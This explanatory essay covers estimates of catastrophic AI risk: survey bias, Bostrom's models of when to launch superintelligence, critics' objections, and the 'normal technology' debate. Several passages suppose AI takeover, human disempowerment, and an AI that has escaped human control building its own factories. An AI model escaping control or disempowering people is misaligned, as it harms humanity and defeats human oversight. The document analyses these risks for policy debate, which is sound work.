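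Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied. That is much higher than the 4% in another large survey that AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses, but the results could still be very biased. Of those who replied, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If people with this view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 17% would produce that result, because the ratio of their replies to everyone else's would be 51 to 83. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* made a similar calculation but thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. If they were only twice as likely to reply, the true share would be about 23%.

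Averages also hide how much people disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, participants estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. Under the simple decision rule, two people with estimates that far apart would often make opposite choices even if they valued the outcomes identically.

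None of these surveys measures how likely a superintelligence is to be indifferent to people. An "extremely bad" outcome could also come from a war fought with AI weapons, or from a dictator who used AI to stay in power permanently. "Disempowerment" also covers futures in which people lose control but everyone lives comfortably. Someone who thought an AI takeover was 20% likely, and accepted Greenblatt's one-in-four chance that a takeover would lead to extinction, would give 5% to extinction but 20% to extinction or disempowerment. Barnett's 5% covers only extinction that misaligned AI causes directly.

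### Why a small cut in risk could justify a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom started from the idea that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the accessible universe, and that each year of delay loses a year of those lives. This might seem to give a utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, an overwhelming reason to develop the technology quickly.

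Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety instead of speed. Suppose the future could last T years and each year is worth v. A delay of d years loses vd. Lowering the risk of extinction by an amount r gains, on average, rvT. The delay is worth it if

rvT > vd, or d < rT.

If T is a billion years and r is one percentage point, any delay shorter than 10 million years is worth it. The value v cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how many people there would be or how happy they were.

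This calculation assumes that the delay is safe. If waiting exposed humanity to some other danger with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, ten years of waiting would cancel the one-point gain. The argument also gives people who may never exist the same weight as people who already do. Bostrom thought that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion. Speed matters more to them because nobody alive today would benefit from an upgrade in 10 million years.

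### Counting only people now alive

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom counts only existing people. His simplest model favours launching superhuman AI over never launching it if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. To find the best time to launch, he assumes that safety research lowers this risk by a fixed proportion each year. He also assumes that people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year before launch and 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful one.

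If the risk starts at p₀ and after t years is p₀e^(−kt), life expectancy is highest when people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If the risk starts at or below p*, they should launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current value each year, so that k is about 0.105 and p* is about 18.6%. In the first year, waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die that year, but an immediate launch would have killed half of them anyway, so waiting is clearly better. Once the risk reaches 18.6%, another year would cut it by less than two points. About 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting no longer helps.

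The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. About 21% of people die in the meantime, but 64% of those now alive survive to enjoy the upgrade, compared with 50% if the launch is immediate. Average remaining life rises from 700 years to about 910. In Bostrom's other cases, the waiting time depends heavily on the pace of safety research.

| Risk at the start | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
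|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In these results, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk with no safety progress falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the upgrade is also twice as good as life now, it rises to about 72%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and people valued all years equally, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

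Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research would speed up once people had the finished system to study. In several of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then by 25% over the next year. This cuts the risk nearly in half, while about 3% of people die of other causes in that time. He therefore often favours a pause before full use.

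He also models fairly weak safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each test four times out of five. The tests still help on average, because people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

People who agree on every probability can still reach opposite decisions, depending on which paper's calculation they use. If the risk is 5%, the median researcher's estimate, and falls by a tenth of its value each year, a one-year delay lowers it by half a percentage point. Under the 2003 calculation, that reduction would justify a delay of up to five million years, assuming a future of a billion years. Under the 2026 calculation, a one-year delay would lead to about five times as many deaths among living people as it prevented, so the launch should go ahead at once.

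### Objections to the 2026 calculation

Commenters on Bostrom's post objected most strongly to leaving out future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out if they had. He also imagined a case in which everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He thought nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet it would not count as a loss in a calculation that includes only the length and quality of existing lives.

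The infertility example is a convincing objection to the model's values. Many living people want their children to have children and humanity to continue, so even an account of what existing people want should include these wishes. But including them might not change the answer much. Suppose each person valued humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive if nobody built a superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would then be 1 − 140/1,500, or about 91%. For it to fall to 10%, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 12,200 extra years of their own lives.

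Another commenter doubted that most people care that strongly about the distant future. He cited falling birth rates and research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom replied to his critics that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view overall. He thought it could be part of a more plausible view and was therefore worth working out separately.

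Häggström had already objected to this kind of defence, which he thought let Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it by saying he had only explored one perspective. He also criticised Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He conceded that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk. He expected that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, the model is a better guide to what would maximise people's life expectancy than to what they would choose.

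Averages can also hide a terrible distribution. A critic used Bostrom's suggestion of counting the expected share of people who die to show that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the simplest test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable on that basis would be highly misleading. His later models give more weight to early years of life than to later ones, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

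He doesn't claim that his waiting times are instructions for governments. A badly run pause might push research into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. It might also let computing power build up, so that AI advanced more suddenly once the pause ended. He discusses these dangers without estimating their probabilities, so we can't tell from the model how much of the benefit of waiting they would cancel.

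### Rejecting both extremes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the idea that a superintelligence would remake the world more or less by itself. They note that many AI executives and the industry's fiercest critics share this belief, which leads the critics to concentrate on slowing AI down. They also reject the opposite position, which treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them.

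They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask how people could make testing faster too. This matters for Bostrom's model, which assumes that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. If the cures took ten years to reach patients, about 22% of the people alive at the launch would die before getting them, at present death rates.

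These bottlenecks might not slow a hostile or indifferent AI as much. A company needs regulators' permission to sell a drug, but an AI that had escaped human control would not ask before building a factory. It would still need materials, machines and time, and people could make these harder to get. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, and they treat alignment as only one of several defences. They also study whether AI could automate AI research. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

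Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, welcomed the position but objected that organisations that change quickly can destroy controls they later wish they had kept. He thought this did not justify leaving everything alone, because the tools would arrive anyway and people would then use them according to old habits.

A more basic disagreement goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous species. A reply by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She argues that AI may differ greatly from earlier technologies, which makes alignment and governance extremely urgent.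 The newer essay comes somewhat closer to her view by calling AI transformative. But stronger hospitals and better computer security would help most against misuse or a limited AI, and much less against a superintelligence that had its own factories and no reason to keep people alive.
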